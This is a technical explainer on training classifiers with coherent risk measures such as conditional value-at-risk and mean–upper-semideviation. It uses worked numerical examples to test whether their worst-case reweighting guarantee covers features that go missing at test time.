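# Training classifiers on tail losses with coherent risk measures, and what this does for robustness to missing features

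## Average loss, large losses and missing inputs

A classifier is a rule for sorting examples into classes, such as images of handwritten digits into the ten numerals or patients into high and low risk. The usual training method picks the rule with the smallest average penalty on examples whose correct class is known. Tail-risk training instead minimises a coherent risk measure, a type of formula from financial mathematics that gives large penalties more weight than small ones. The best known is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the largest penalties, such as the top 5%.

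*Robust and Fair Multi-class Classification via Systemic Risk* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2025) recommends coherent risk measures for noisy, corrupted or scarce data, and one of its experiments removes nine-tenths of the pixels from images of digits. Inputs often go missing once a classifier is in use, so a training method that limited the resulting errors would be valuable. It is hard to establish whether tail-risk training does this, partly because "missing inputs" covers several different problems.

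### From features to losses

Each example consists of features x and a label y. A feature is one measured input, such as the brightness of a pixel or a column in a table of patients. The label is the correct class, written as +1 or −1 when there are two classes. Most classifiers compute a score f(x) from the features, then predict +1 if the score is zero or more and −1 if it is negative. In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the features.

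The margin is the label times the score, m = y·f(x). The prediction is correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative, and the margin's size shows how far the example is from the point where the prediction would flip. With more than two classes, the classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is then the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes.

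A loss function turns the prediction on one example into a penalty. The 0/1 loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so its average is the error rate. Most users care about the error rate, but it is hard to minimise directly. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that this is NP-hard even for linear rules, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Gradient methods, which adjust a classifier's weights in small steps that lower the loss, also fail because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes the number of errors, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere.

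Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a continuous penalty that stands in for the count of errors. The two that matter here are the hinge loss and cross-entropy. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m), which is zero when the margin m is at least 1 and increases linearly as m falls below 1. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. For two classes, if the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−f) converts the score f to a probability, cross-entropy equals log(1 + e^−m).

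| Margin | 0/1 loss | Hinge loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 0.52 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.97 |
| −2 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.13 |

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), also called risk-neutral training, chooses the classifier h with the smallest average loss on n training examples z₁, …, zₙ. It minimises

(1/n) · [ℓ(h; z₁) + ℓ(h; z₂) + … + ℓ(h; zₙ)]

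where ℓ is the chosen loss. In practice engineers often add a penalty on large weights. For a linear classifier with hinge loss the penalty is essential, because without it one could inflate every margin simply by multiplying all the weights by a large number. ERM with hinge loss and a squared weight penalty is the support vector machine.

The case for using the average loss rests on the assumption that the training examples and later ones are independent draws from the same distribution, so that the training average estimates the loss to expect in use. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, note that a classifier with an excellent average may still do badly on a rare class or an under-represented group, fail when the distribution changes, or have no defence against rare but catastrophic events.

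### Ten losses with the same average

Suppose classifier A has a hinge loss of 0.1 on eight of ten training examples, 1.0 on the ninth and 3.0 on the tenth, for an average of 0.48. Classifier B has a loss of 0.48 on all ten, so its average is the same. ERM ranks them equally. If B's loss were 0.49 on every example, ERM would select A.

A and B have very different margins. B classifies all ten examples correctly, but with a modest margin of 0.52 on each. A has a margin of 0.9 on eight examples, 0 on the ninth and −2 on the tenth, which it misclassifies. The average loss doesn't reflect this difference because it gives every example the same weight, 1/n, so a reduction of 0.1 counts as much on an example whose loss is already small as on the one with a loss of 3.0. Cross-entropy would separate these two classifiers, at 0.55 for A and 0.47 for B, but it produces ties between other pairs. The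 average of the worst tenth of the losses is 3.0 for A and 0.48 for B, so B is clearly better under a criterion based on the tail.

That is not always the right choice, because the tenth example might be mislabeled. In that case A should have a large loss on it, and training to reduce that loss would teach the classifier a mistake. Holland and Tanabe distinguish two traditions. Robust statistics tries to limit the influence of extreme values, while risk-averse learning deliberately emphasizes them. Both are called robust, but the first would reduce the tenth example's influence on training and the second would increase it.

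### How inputs go missing

Inputs can be missing because of equipment problems. A blocked sensor leaves a self-driving car with an incomplete picture, and a weather station loses a column of data when an instrument wears out. People's choices can also leave inputs missing. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (Khosravi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) mentions doctors who use the same classifier but order different tests for their patients, and the classifier's developer cannot know in advance which tests they will order. A data supplier may also drop a column from a table, or a hand may cover part of a photographed object.

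Record-keeping produces gaps that are harder to spot. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) looked at 121,329 adults whom a regional healthcare provider had tested for COVID-19. Only 40.5% had a vaccination on record, although between 75.7% and 90.3% of the region's adults had received at least one dose. Many of the others had presumably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy or a stadium. The database does not distinguish them from people who were never vaccinated. Adding a question about vaccination to the intake form would therefore change the data even if nobody's health changed.

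A missing value can be informative. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of a trauma patient who cannot tell the hospital which medicines she takes because she has a brain injury, so the empty field is evidence of the injury. Statisticians distinguish values that go missing regardless of the data, values whose absence depends only on observed data, and values whose absence depends on something unobserved. Experiments often delete pixels at random, which is the first and simplest kind.

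Most classifiers need a number for every feature, so a missing value has to be replaced, and the choice of replacement matters a good deal. Suppose a linear classifier gives an example with label +1 a score of 1.5, and a temperature reading of 20 degrees, with weight 0.1, adds 2.0 to that score.

- Blanking writes a zero. The score falls to −0.5, the prediction is now wrong, and the hinge loss goes from 0 to 1.5.
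- Mean imputation writes the average from the training data. If that is 18 degrees, the score is 1.3 and the hinge loss stays at 0.
- Noise writes a random value over the true one, or adds a random error to it. A random reading between 0 and 40 degrees puts the score anywhere from −0.5 to 3.5.

The same broken thermometer can therefore ruin the prediction or barely change it, depending on the value that replaces its reading. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for tables that lose columns, uses mean imputation because filling in zeros would add an artificial shift to the effect of the missing column. But mean imputation ignores what the remaining features reveal about the missing one, and Khosravi and colleagues show that it can make a logistic classifier's probabilities too extreme. A marker that records which values are missing helps with a different problem by letting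 the classifier distinguish a blanked pixel from a truly black one.

### Gaps in training, in use, or in both

Experiments on missing inputs differ in where the gaps occur, and a result for one arrangement does not carry over to another.

In test-only removal, the classifier trains on complete examples but loses features in use, as when a sensor fails. Training to a low average loss does not protect against this, as an example from Zhou and colleagues shows when numbers are added. The example concerns predicting a quantity, with squared error as the loss. The input X₁ is random with variance 1, X₂ is −3X₁ plus noise, and the outcome is 3X₁ + X₂ plus noise, with both noises also of variance 1. With both inputs present, the best linear predictor has an average squared error of 1. If X₁ is blanked, its error rises to 10. Always predicting the mean would give an error of 2.

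A classifier is robust to missing features if it keeps predicting well as features are removed. In the relevant comparison, ERM and the tail-risk method use the same complete training data, type of classifier and surrogate loss. The same features are then removed from the same test examples, and the gaps are filled in the same way. The comparison should also include a test with no features removed. If the tail-risk classifier is two points better on complete inputs and stays two points better as features are removed, it is a better classifier overall, and the gain has little to do with missing features.

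The size of the drop is not enough to judge a model by either. Cheng and colleagues measure robustness by the relative change in performance. On two-class tasks with 40% of the features removed, a neural network called NODE lost 3.1% of its accuracy, while CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, lost 10.5%. Yet CatBoost still ranked fourth of 24 models by accuracy and NODE twentieth, because NODE was less accurate to begin with.

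The choice of settings can also bias this comparison, because tail-risk training has at least one more setting than ERM, the weight given to the tail. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, trained three classifiers on complete data from 64 datasets and picked the best one on validation data with gaps. When the validation gaps were scattered and the test gaps came in one block, or the reverse, the chosen classifier was 1.14 percentage points worse on average than one picked on matching gaps. With 30% of the values missing, it was 2.46 points worse. Differences between training methods are often no larger than that, so both methods need the same validation data and tuning effort.

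Removal throughout means that training and test data have the same kind of gaps, as when a hospital has never ordered a certain test for most of its patients. The training examples then represent what the classifier will meet, so the standard argument for ERM applies. Catoire and colleagues cite a result that makes ERM a strong competitor. If a sufficiently flexible learner is trained on data whose gaps have been filled with almost any fixed function of the observed features, its average performance approaches the best possible as the data grow, whatever caused the gaps. An advantage for tail-risk training would therefore have to come from small samples, from a restricted class of classifiers such as linear ones, or from a measure of success other than the average. "Robust" in this case means accurate on little information, which can be tested by training and evaluating both methods on equally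 incomplete data, at several levels of removal and several sample sizes.

In the last arrangement, the training data is corrupted and the test data is clean. This can happen when a classifier is trained on an archive in poor condition and then used on images from new cameras that work well. A method is robust here if it learns nearly the same rule from the damaged data as it would from good data. Both methods should be trained on the same damaged examples and tested on the same clean set, with ERM trained on undamaged data as an upper reference.

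Dentcheva and Tian give both methods the same split of the data. They perturb the training images and stress that the test images are unchanged, so an experiment of this kind can't show how a classifier would handle failing sensors. A classifier that learns well from poor images may still fail when features are missing at test time.

### Why large losses might matter for missing inputs

Tail-risk training changes how the losses on the training examples are combined. Unlike methods that delete inputs during training, such as the one in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014), it has no term in its objective for inputs that may later go missing. This raises the question of whether training on large losses helps when inputs are missing.

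There is some reason to expect training on tail losses to help with missing features. A missing value does little harm if it was close to its average but can do a lot if it was far from it, so the damage tends to be concentrated in a few large errors. Liu, Zachariah and Stoica (2019), in *Robust Prediction when Features are Missing*, built a predictor for those cases. On simulated data with 1,000 training examples, it cut the squared error by 71% where the missing feature was an outlier and raised it by 30% elsewhere, compared with the predictor that had the lowest average error. On real air-pollution data, it cut the error by about 11% on the outlying cases and raised it by 0.4% on the others. However, their method uses information during training about which feature will be absent. Training with a coherent risk measure on complete data doesn't use that information, and it emphasizes examples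 that are hard when every feature is present.

The two classifiers with an average loss of 0.48 show how much this can matter. Suppose one feature contributes 0.5 to the margin of every example in both classifiers, and blanking removes that contribution. B's margins shrink from 0.52 to 0.02 and it still gets all ten examples right, while A gets eight right. If the feature contributes 0.6 instead, B's margins fall to −0.08 and it gets all ten wrong, while A still gets eight right.

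## Coherent risk measures and how they weight losses

Classifiers A and B have the same average loss, but they differ in the average of the worst tenth of their losses. Other formulas, such as the single largest loss, would also distinguish them, but some make poor training objectives. The average plus a multiple of the standard deviation can rise when the loss on an example falls, and the loss that only one example in ten exceeds can have false minima where training gets stuck. Banks faced a similar choice when they wanted one number for the risk of a portfolio. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that such a number should have, and called a measure with all four coherent.

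### Four axioms

Let Z be the list of a classifier's losses on the training examples, and ρ(Z) the single number that a risk measure computes from it. Artzner and colleagues wrote about financial positions, where large values are good. Dentcheva and Tian state the axioms for classification errors, where large values are bad:

- Convexity: ρ(λZ + (1 − λ)Z′) ≤ λρ(Z) + (1 − λ)ρ(Z′) for every λ between 0 and 1.
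- Monotonicity: ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) if no loss in Z is larger than the corresponding loss in Z′.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(tZ) = tρ(Z) for every t > 0.
- Translation: ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a for every constant a.

Monotonicity is the easiest property to justify. If one classifier does at least as well as another on every example, its risk must not be higher, so making a prediction worse never lowers the objective.

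Positive homogeneity and translation ensure that changing the loss's units or zero point doesn't change how a coherent measure ranks classifiers. For example, some programs compute cross-entropy with base-2 instead of natural logarithms, which multiplies every loss, and therefore every classifier's risk, by 1.44. The two axioms also imply that a constant loss has a risk equal to that constant. Classifier B has a loss of 0.48 on every example, so its risk is 0.48 under every coherent measure, and the measures can disagree only about the risk of A.

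Convexity matters mainly for computation. For a linear classifier, hinge loss and cross-entropy are convex in the weights, so averaging the weights of two classifiers gives a loss on each example that is at most the average of their two losses. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, shows that a coherent risk measure preserves this property. By monotonicity, the averaged classifier's risk is at most the risk of the averaged losses, which by convexity is at most the average of the two classifiers' risks. The training objective is therefore convex, and any local minimum is a global minimum. For a neural network, the losses are not convex in the weights, so this guarantee does not hold, whichever risk measure is used.

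Artzner and colleagues used subadditivity, ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′), in place of convexity. The two are equivalent for a positively homogeneous measure. For a bank, subadditivity means that merging two portfolios does not create extra risk.

The axioms do not require any emphasis on large losses. The plain average satisfies all four, and so does a rule that uses only the loss on the seventh of ten training examples. Rockafellar therefore adds a separate condition for risk aversion, that ρ(Z) must exceed the average unless all the losses are equal.

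### Value-at-risk

When the axioms appeared, banks and their regulators mostly used value-at-risk, a quantile of the losses. At tail fraction α, it is the smallest number such that at most a share α of the losses are larger. For classifier A at α = 0.2 it is 0.1, because only two of the ten losses are larger. B's value-at-risk is 0.48, so A is safer by this measure, and would still be if A's largest loss were 300 instead of 3. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain that value-at-risk gives the minimum loss in the worst cases, whereas most people would want to know the expected loss in those cases.

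Value-at-risk also fails subadditivity, as two linear classifiers, C and D, show on a set of ten examples. C has a margin of −2 on the first example and 1 on the others, so its hinge loss is 3 on the first and 0 elsewhere. D has a loss of 3 on the second example and 0 elsewhere. At α = 0.1, value-at-risk is the second-largest of the ten losses, so it is 0 for both classifiers. Adding their losses example by example gives two losses of 3 and eight of 0, so the value-at-risk of the sum is 3, which is more than 0 + 0.

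This makes training harder. If you average the weights of C and D, the new classifier has a margin of −0.5 and a hinge loss of 1.5 on each of the first two examples. Its value-at-risk is 1.5, so the objective rises from 0 to 1.5 and falls back to 0 on the straight path from C to D. The average of the worst tenth instead falls from 3 to 1.5 at the halfway point and rises back to 3. Ignoring the example with the largest loss could help if it were mislabeled, but the objective would still have separate valleys.

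*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, 2001) gives an example with two bonds that never default together. Each bond normally repays 100, but it repays 90 with probability 2% and 70 with probability 3%, so its expected repayment is 98.9. Measuring losses from the expected repayment, the 5% value-at-risk is 8.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the pair, which is more than the sum of 17.8. An investor who minimised value-at-risk would therefore put everything into one bond. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases is 20.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 41.8, so by this measure holding both reduces the risk.

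### Conditional value-at-risk

CVaR is this average of the worst cases, the mean of the largest αn of the n training losses. At α = 0.2, A's CVaR is (3.0 + 1.0)/2 = 2.0, and B's is 0.48. If αn is not a whole number, the smallest loss in the tail gets only fractional weight. At α = 0.15, the tail holds 1.5 examples, so A's CVaR is (3.0 + 0.5 × 1.0)/1.5 = 2.33.

Acerbi and Tasche give a short proof that CVaR is subadditive. On the αn examples where the combined loss Z + Z′ is largest, the Z losses cannot add up to more than the αn largest Z losses, and the same is true of Z′. The tail average of the sum is therefore no larger than the sum of the tail averages.

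Acerbi and Tasche's companion paper, *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, shows that the shortcut of averaging all losses at or above the value-at-risk can fail to be coherent when the loss distribution has jumps, as it always does on a finite training set. For A at α = 0.2, the value-at-risk is 0.1 and all ten losses are at least 0.1, so the shortcut gives 0.48, the plain average.

Sorting is awkward during training because the order of the losses changes with the weights. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that avoids it:

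CVaR(Z) = minimum over η of { η + E[(Z − η)+]/α }

Here E is the average over the examples, η is a threshold, and (Z − η)+ is the amount by which the loss Z exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't. For classifier A at α = 0.2, the formula works out as follows.

| Threshold η | Average excess E[(Z − η)+] | η + excess/0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
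| 2.0 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The minimum is 2.0, as it should be. To see why the best threshold is a quantile, suppose η rises by a small amount. The first term grows by that amount, and the second shrinks by that amount multiplied by the share of losses above η and divided by α. Raising η therefore reduces the total if more than a share α of the losses lie above it, and increases the total if fewer do. The two changes cancel when the share is exactly α. For A, this holds for every threshold from 0.1 up to just below 1.0, which is why the table has a flat stretch, with the value-at-risk, 0.1, at its left end. At such a threshold, the second term is the average excess of the tail over η, so adding η gives the tail average.

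Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed a continuous loss distribution. Their follow-up paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), extends the theory to discrete distributions, such as the distribution of losses over a training set.

To train a classifier with weights w, one then minimises

η + (1/(αn)) · [(ℓ(w; z₁) − η)+ + … + (ℓ(w; zₙ) − η)+]

over w and η together, as if the threshold were one more weight. This keeps a convex problem convex. If the loss ℓ is convex in w, then ℓ − η is convex in w and η jointly. Replacing negative values with zero preserves convexity, because the function max(·, 0) is convex and never decreases, and so does adding up the results. If the losses are linear in the weights, an extra variable and two linear inequalities can replace each (·)+ term, and the whole problem becomes a linear program. Rockafellar and Uryasev solved such programs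 for a three-asset portfolio with up to 20,000 simulated outcomes, in a minute and a half at most on a 300 MHz computer.

A low CVaR also limits the number of errors, since CVaR is never smaller than value-at-risk. A hinge loss above 1 means a negative margin. If the CVaR of the hinge losses at α = 0.1 is at most 1, the value-at-risk is at most 1 too, so no more than a tenth of the training examples have negative margins.

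Reducing losses in the tail may increase them on other examples. *Superquantiles at Work* (Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues, 2022), which calls CVaR the superquantile, fits a curve to artificial data in which 80% of the points follow one quadratic and 20% follow a very different one. Compared with ordinary least squares, training on CVaR with α = 0.1 reduced the 95th percentile of the absolute errors from 24.00 to 17.83, but raised the average error from 7.23 to 10.62 and the 80th percentile from 9.73 to 13.94. This was a regression task on data that suited the method, but a classifier with limited flexibility faces the same trade-off.

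### Mean–upper-semideviation

At α = 0.2, eight of A's ten losses have no effect on its CVaR. If all eight rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their margins would shrink from 0.9 to 0.1 and the CVaR would still be 2.0. Mean–upper-semideviation, by contrast, depends on every loss. It adds to the average a penalty for losses above the average:

ρ(Z) = E[Z] + κ · (E[((Z − E[Z])+)^p])^(1/p)

The factor κ is between 0 and 1 and sets the strength of the penalty. The order p is at least 1, and a higher order gives more weight to the largest excesses. *A Stochastic Subgradient Method for Distributionally Robust Non-Convex Learning* (Gürbüzbalaban, Ruszczyński and Zhu, 2020) uses order one, so the penalty is κ times the average excess.

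A's average loss is 0.48. Two of its ten losses exceed this average, by 2.52 and 0.52, so the average excess across all ten examples is 0.304. At κ = 1, the order-one risk is 0.48 + 0.304 = 0.784. If the eight small losses rose to 0.9, the risk would increase to 1.31.

The order-one risk depends only on the total excess over the average, not on how that excess is divided among the losses. If A's two large losses were 2.0 and 2.0 instead of 3.0 and 1.0, the risk would still be 0.784. CVaR at α = 0.2 would not change either, but at α = 0.1 it would fall from 3.0 to 2.0. The order-two risk would also fall, from 1.29 to 1.16. As long as the average stays the same, no version of the semideviation depends on how the losses below it are spread.

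The order-one measure is closely related to CVaR. If s is the share of examples with above-average losses, it equals

(1 − κs) · E[Z] + κs · (CVaR at tail fraction s)

For A, s is 0.2, and 0.8 × 0.48 + 0.2 × 2.0 is again 0.784. Order-one semideviation is a mixture of the average and a CVaR, but the data determine both the tail fraction and the CVaR's weight. When a few examples have very large losses and the rest have small ones, s is small and the mixture is mostly the average. An engineer who wants a fixed mixture can choose one directly, because Rockafellar shows that a weighted average of coherent measures is coherent. For example, half the average plus half the CVaR at α = 0.2 gives A a risk of 1.24.

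### Risk as the worst reweighting

A second description of coherent measures shows how much each example counts. Give each of the n examples a weight wᵢ that is zero or more, so that the weights average 1. The weighted average loss is

(1/n) · [w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂ + … + wₙZₙ]

ERM sets every weight to 1. Rockafellar presents a theorem that, under a technical continuity condition, a risk measure is coherent exactly when it equals the largest weighted average loss over some fixed set of weightings. This is called the dual representation, and the set of weightings is called the ambiguity set. Choosing a coherent measure therefore amounts to choosing an ambiguity set.

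One direction of the theorem is easy to check. The weights are never negative, so increasing the losses cannot reduce a weighted average. The weights average 1, so adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the result. Multiplying the losses by a positive number multiplies every weighted average, and therefore their maximum, by that number. The maximum is also convex, because each weighted average is linear in the losses.

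For CVaR, the ambiguity set contains every weighting in which no weight exceeds 1/α. The worst-case weighting gives the maximum weight to the largest losses until the weights add up to n. At α = 0.2 the maximum is 5, and A's ten weights must add up to 10, so the losses of 3.0 and 1.0 each get weight 5 and the other eight get weight 0. The weighted average is (5 × 3.0 + 5 × 1.0)/10 = 2.0, the same as the tail average.

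For order-one semideviation, the weights have the form 1 + ζ − E[ζ], where each example's ζ lies between 0 and κ. The weighted average loss then equals E[Z] + E[ζ(Z − E[Z])], which is largest when ζ is κ on examples with above-average losses and 0 on the rest. For A with κ = 1, ζ is 1 on two examples out of ten, so E[ζ] is 0.2. The two large losses get weight 1 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.8 and the eight small ones get 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The weighted average loss is therefore (1.8 × 3.0 + 1.8 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.8)/10 = 0.784.

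The formula also shows why κ must not exceed 1. The difference ζ − E[ζ] lies between −κ and κ, so the weights stay between 1 − κ and 1 + κ. If κ were above 1, some weights could be negative, which would break monotonicity. For higher orders, Dentcheva and Tian limit the size of ζ as a whole instead of limiting each ζ, so a single example can get a weight well above 2.

| Measure | Weight on 3.0 | Weight on 1.0 | Weight on each 0.1 | Risk of A |
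|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (CVaR, α = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Semideviation, p = 1, κ = 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.784 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Semideviation, p = 2, κ = 1 | 3.72 | 1.27 | 0.63 | 1.29 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.15 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Maximum (CVaR, α = 0.1) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The mean and the maximum are the two ends of the CVaR family. At α = 1 no weight may exceed 1, and since the weights average 1, they must all equal 1. As α approaches 0 the cap disappears and all the weight can go to the largest loss. With ten examples this already happens at α = 0.1, but with 60,000 examples the same α would spread the weight over 6,000 of them. The table also shows that order-one semideviation is mild. Even at κ = 1 its weights never exceed 2, which is the cap for CVaR at α = 0.5, so its value can never be higher than that CVaR.

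At each training step, ERM updates the classifier using the average of the gradients on the individual examples, while tail-risk training averages them using the same worst-case weights. *First-Order Optimization for Superquantile-Based Supervised Learning* (Laguel, Malick and Harchaoui, 2020) derives this for CVaR and finds that only examples with losses at or above the quantile contribute. For A at α = 0.2, eight of the ten examples would have no influence on the next step. After that step, the weights move to whichever examples then have the largest losses, so different examples may influence the following one. A fixed extra weight on a rare class does not adjust in this way.

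Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst average loss over a set of distributions. Researchers often define this set directly, for example as all distributions within some distance of the data. With a coherent risk measure, the measure's formula determines the set. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues note that their semideviation problem remains an ordinary convex minimisation when the loss is convex. Every distribution in the set reweights the training examples, which limits the changes in the data that it can represent.

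### Variance penalties and exponential tilting

An older way to discourage large losses is to add a multiple of the standard deviation to the average loss, but this breaks monotonicity. Suppose a classifier has a loss of 1 on each of ten examples, so the average plus one standard deviation is 1. If the loss on one example falls to 0, the average drops to 0.9, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.3 and the total increases to 1.2. The improved example now has a weight of −2, so the next training step would push its loss back up. Mean–upper-semideviation penalizes only deviations above the average, and at order one with κ = 1 it falls from 1 to 0.99 in the same example.

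A variance penalty also breaks positive homogeneity, since doubling the losses quadruples the variance. In this example, the average plus the variance falls from 1 to 0.99, as it should, but with losses ten times as large it would rise from 10 to 18. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that minimising the variance, the value-at-risk or the CVaR gives the same portfolio if losses are normally distributed, α is at most 0.5 and the required return is binding. Classification losses are rarely close to normal, because most are near zero and a few are large.

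Exponential tilting, also called entropic risk, replaces the average with (1/t) · log E[e^(tZ)] for some t > 0. It satisfies convexity, monotonicity and translation but not positive homogeneity. At t = 1, classifier A has an entropic risk of 1.15. Doubling all its losses would raise the risk to 3.74 instead of 2.30, so a change of units can affect which classifier is best unless t changes too. Rockafellar still calls this measure coherent in an extended sense.

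Its dual representation allows every weighting but subtracts a penalty, E[w log w]/t, that grows as the weights become more unequal. For A at t = 1, the worst-case weights are 6.35 on the loss of 3.0, 0.86 on the loss of 1.0 and 0.35 on each of the others. The weighted average is 2.02, and subtracting the penalty of 0.87 leaves 1.15. The weight on an example grows exponentially with its loss. If A's largest loss were 10 instead of 3, perhaps because of a wrong label, that example would get a weight of 9.99 out of a possible 10. CVaR at α = 0.2 would give it 5, and order-one semideviation at κ = 1 would give it 1.9.

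## Whether the guarantee covers missing features

A coherent risk measure equals the largest weighted average loss over its ambiguity set, and several papers treat this as a reason to expect robustness. Dentcheva and Tian attribute a "built-in robustness" to coherent measures and extend it to polluted data, mislabeling and general perturbations of the distribution. Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and Ruszczyński (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning with Weakly Convex Losses*, present the ambiguity set of order-one semideviation as protection against perturbed input data. Removing features perturbs the inputs, so this protection might seem to include it. The argument has three premises:

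1. A classifier's risk is at least as large as its average loss under every distribution in the ambiguity set.
2. Feature removal changes the distribution of the data.
3. The changed distribution lies in the ambiguity set.

If all three hold, the average loss on the incomplete data cannot exceed the risk that training minimised.

The first premise is a theorem about the risk over the whole population, but training measures the risk on a sample. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) bounds the difference for a fixed classifier, and the bound contains the factor 1/α. If the losses have a bounded second moment, keeping the same bound when α falls from 1 to 0.1 takes 100 times as many examples. The theorem also doesn't establish which of two classifiers will have the lower loss on a particular changed distribution. A classifier trained with ERM usually has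 a higher CVaR than one trained to minimize CVaR, but its loss on that distribution may still be lower.

The second premise is true when features are removed only at test time. Zhou and colleagues call this kind of change missingness shift, in which the complete features and labels have the same distribution in training and in use, but the process that hides features differs. Careful data collection can cause this shift. Catoire and colleagues point out that developers sometimes collect extra measurements to avoid gaps in the training data, even though those measurements won't be available in use.

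When features are removed throughout, the second premise is false because the training data and later data have the same gaps. If tail-risk training does better in this case, it is only because the classifier learned more from the same data.

The third premise is the weak one. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, notes that when the reference distribution is discrete, as it is for a training set, reweighting sets contain only distributions over the same points. Reweighting can make a few dark photographs count for most of a collection, but it cannot produce a photograph with the left half blocked if the collection has none.

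### How common the gaps must already be

Suppose 5% of rows lack a certain feature in training and 50% lack it in deployment. Suppose also that the mix of labels and other features stays the same within the incomplete rows and within the complete rows. To make the training data match deployment, the incomplete rows need a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10 and the complete rows need a weight of 0.50/0.95 ≈ 0.53. CVaR allows weights up to 1/α, so it covers this shift if α is 0.1 or less.

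More generally, the guarantee covers a change in the share of incomplete rows from r to s only if α is no larger than r/s and no larger than (1 − r)/(1 − s). Laguel and colleagues describe the same condition for a model trained on data from many phones. For each group, they divide its share of the training data by its share of a new phone's data. The smallest of these ratios measures how typical the phone's data is, and CVaR covers the phone if α is no larger than that ratio. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which CVaR's set contains every subpopulation that makes up a share α of the training distribution. At α = 0.05, the set therefore includes a distribution in which every row lacks the feature.

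Order-one semideviation covers a much smaller increase in incomplete rows than order two. At κ = 1, its weight formula, 1 + ζ − E[ζ], gives incomplete rows a weight of at most 1 + 1 − 0.05 = 1.95, which covers a rise in their share of the data from 5% to 9.75%. Order two allows a weight of up to 5.25, which covers a rise to 26%.

Published tests often use larger shifts. *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (2026) trains with missing rates of 10% or 30% and tests at rates of up to 70%. If only one feature can go missing, the conditions are as follows, with the highest missing rate that each semideviation covers at κ = 1 in brackets.

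| Missing in training | Missing in use | Weight needed | Largest α for CVaR | Order one | Order two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 10 | 0.10 | No (9.75%) | No (26%) |
| 10% | 30% | 3 | 0.33 | No (19%) | Yes (38%) |
| 10% | 70% | 7 | 0.14 | No (19%) | No (38%) |
| 30% | 50% | 1.67 | 0.60 | Yes (51%) | Yes (68%) |
| 30% | 70% | 2.33 | 0.43 | No (51%) | No (68%) |

The condition becomes much stricter with several features because the ratios multiply. If three features go missing independently and each one's rate rises from 10% to 30%, rows that lack all three become 27 times as common, so α must be at most 0.037. With ten features, rows that lack all ten become 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as common. For an image of 784 pixels, a rise from 10% to 20% would make a typical resulting pattern of missing pixels around 10¹⁵ times as common, which no usable α allows. The classifier might still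 do well on such images, since its losses on new patterns may resemble its losses on old ones, but the ambiguity set doesn't guarantee it.

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, two features are copies of the same quantity. In training, the first is nearly always missing and the second nearly always present, and in use this is reversed. The best linear predictor for the training data relies on the second copy, so in use it does hardly better than predicting the mean. If "nearly always" means 95% of the time, rows with only the first copy rise from 0.25% to 90.25% of the data. These rows need a weight of 361, which the guarantee covers only if α is 0.0028 or less. At α = 0.0028, the tail would contain about 28 of 10,000 training rows.

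Another scenario in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* keeps the missing rate the same but changes which rows have gaps. Suppose one patient in ten is ill, and 5% of patients lack a test result. If the gaps are random in training, ill patients without a result make up 0.5% of the rows. If only ill patients lack the result in deployment, this group makes up 5% of the rows, so it again needs a weight of 10. If the gaps in training had affected only healthy patients, CVaR would not cover the change at any α.

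These calculations don't need a marker that records which values are missing, because the weights apply to whole rows, but a marker does change what the classifier can learn. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the gaps are random, or depend only on features that are always present, the correct prediction for a given row and marker is the same in training and in use. With enough data, a flexible classifier trained with ERM can learn that prediction without reweighting, as long as the patterns of missing values that occur in use also occur in training. A simpler classifier may need reweighting, and the standard method is to weight each row by how much more common it will be in use than in training.

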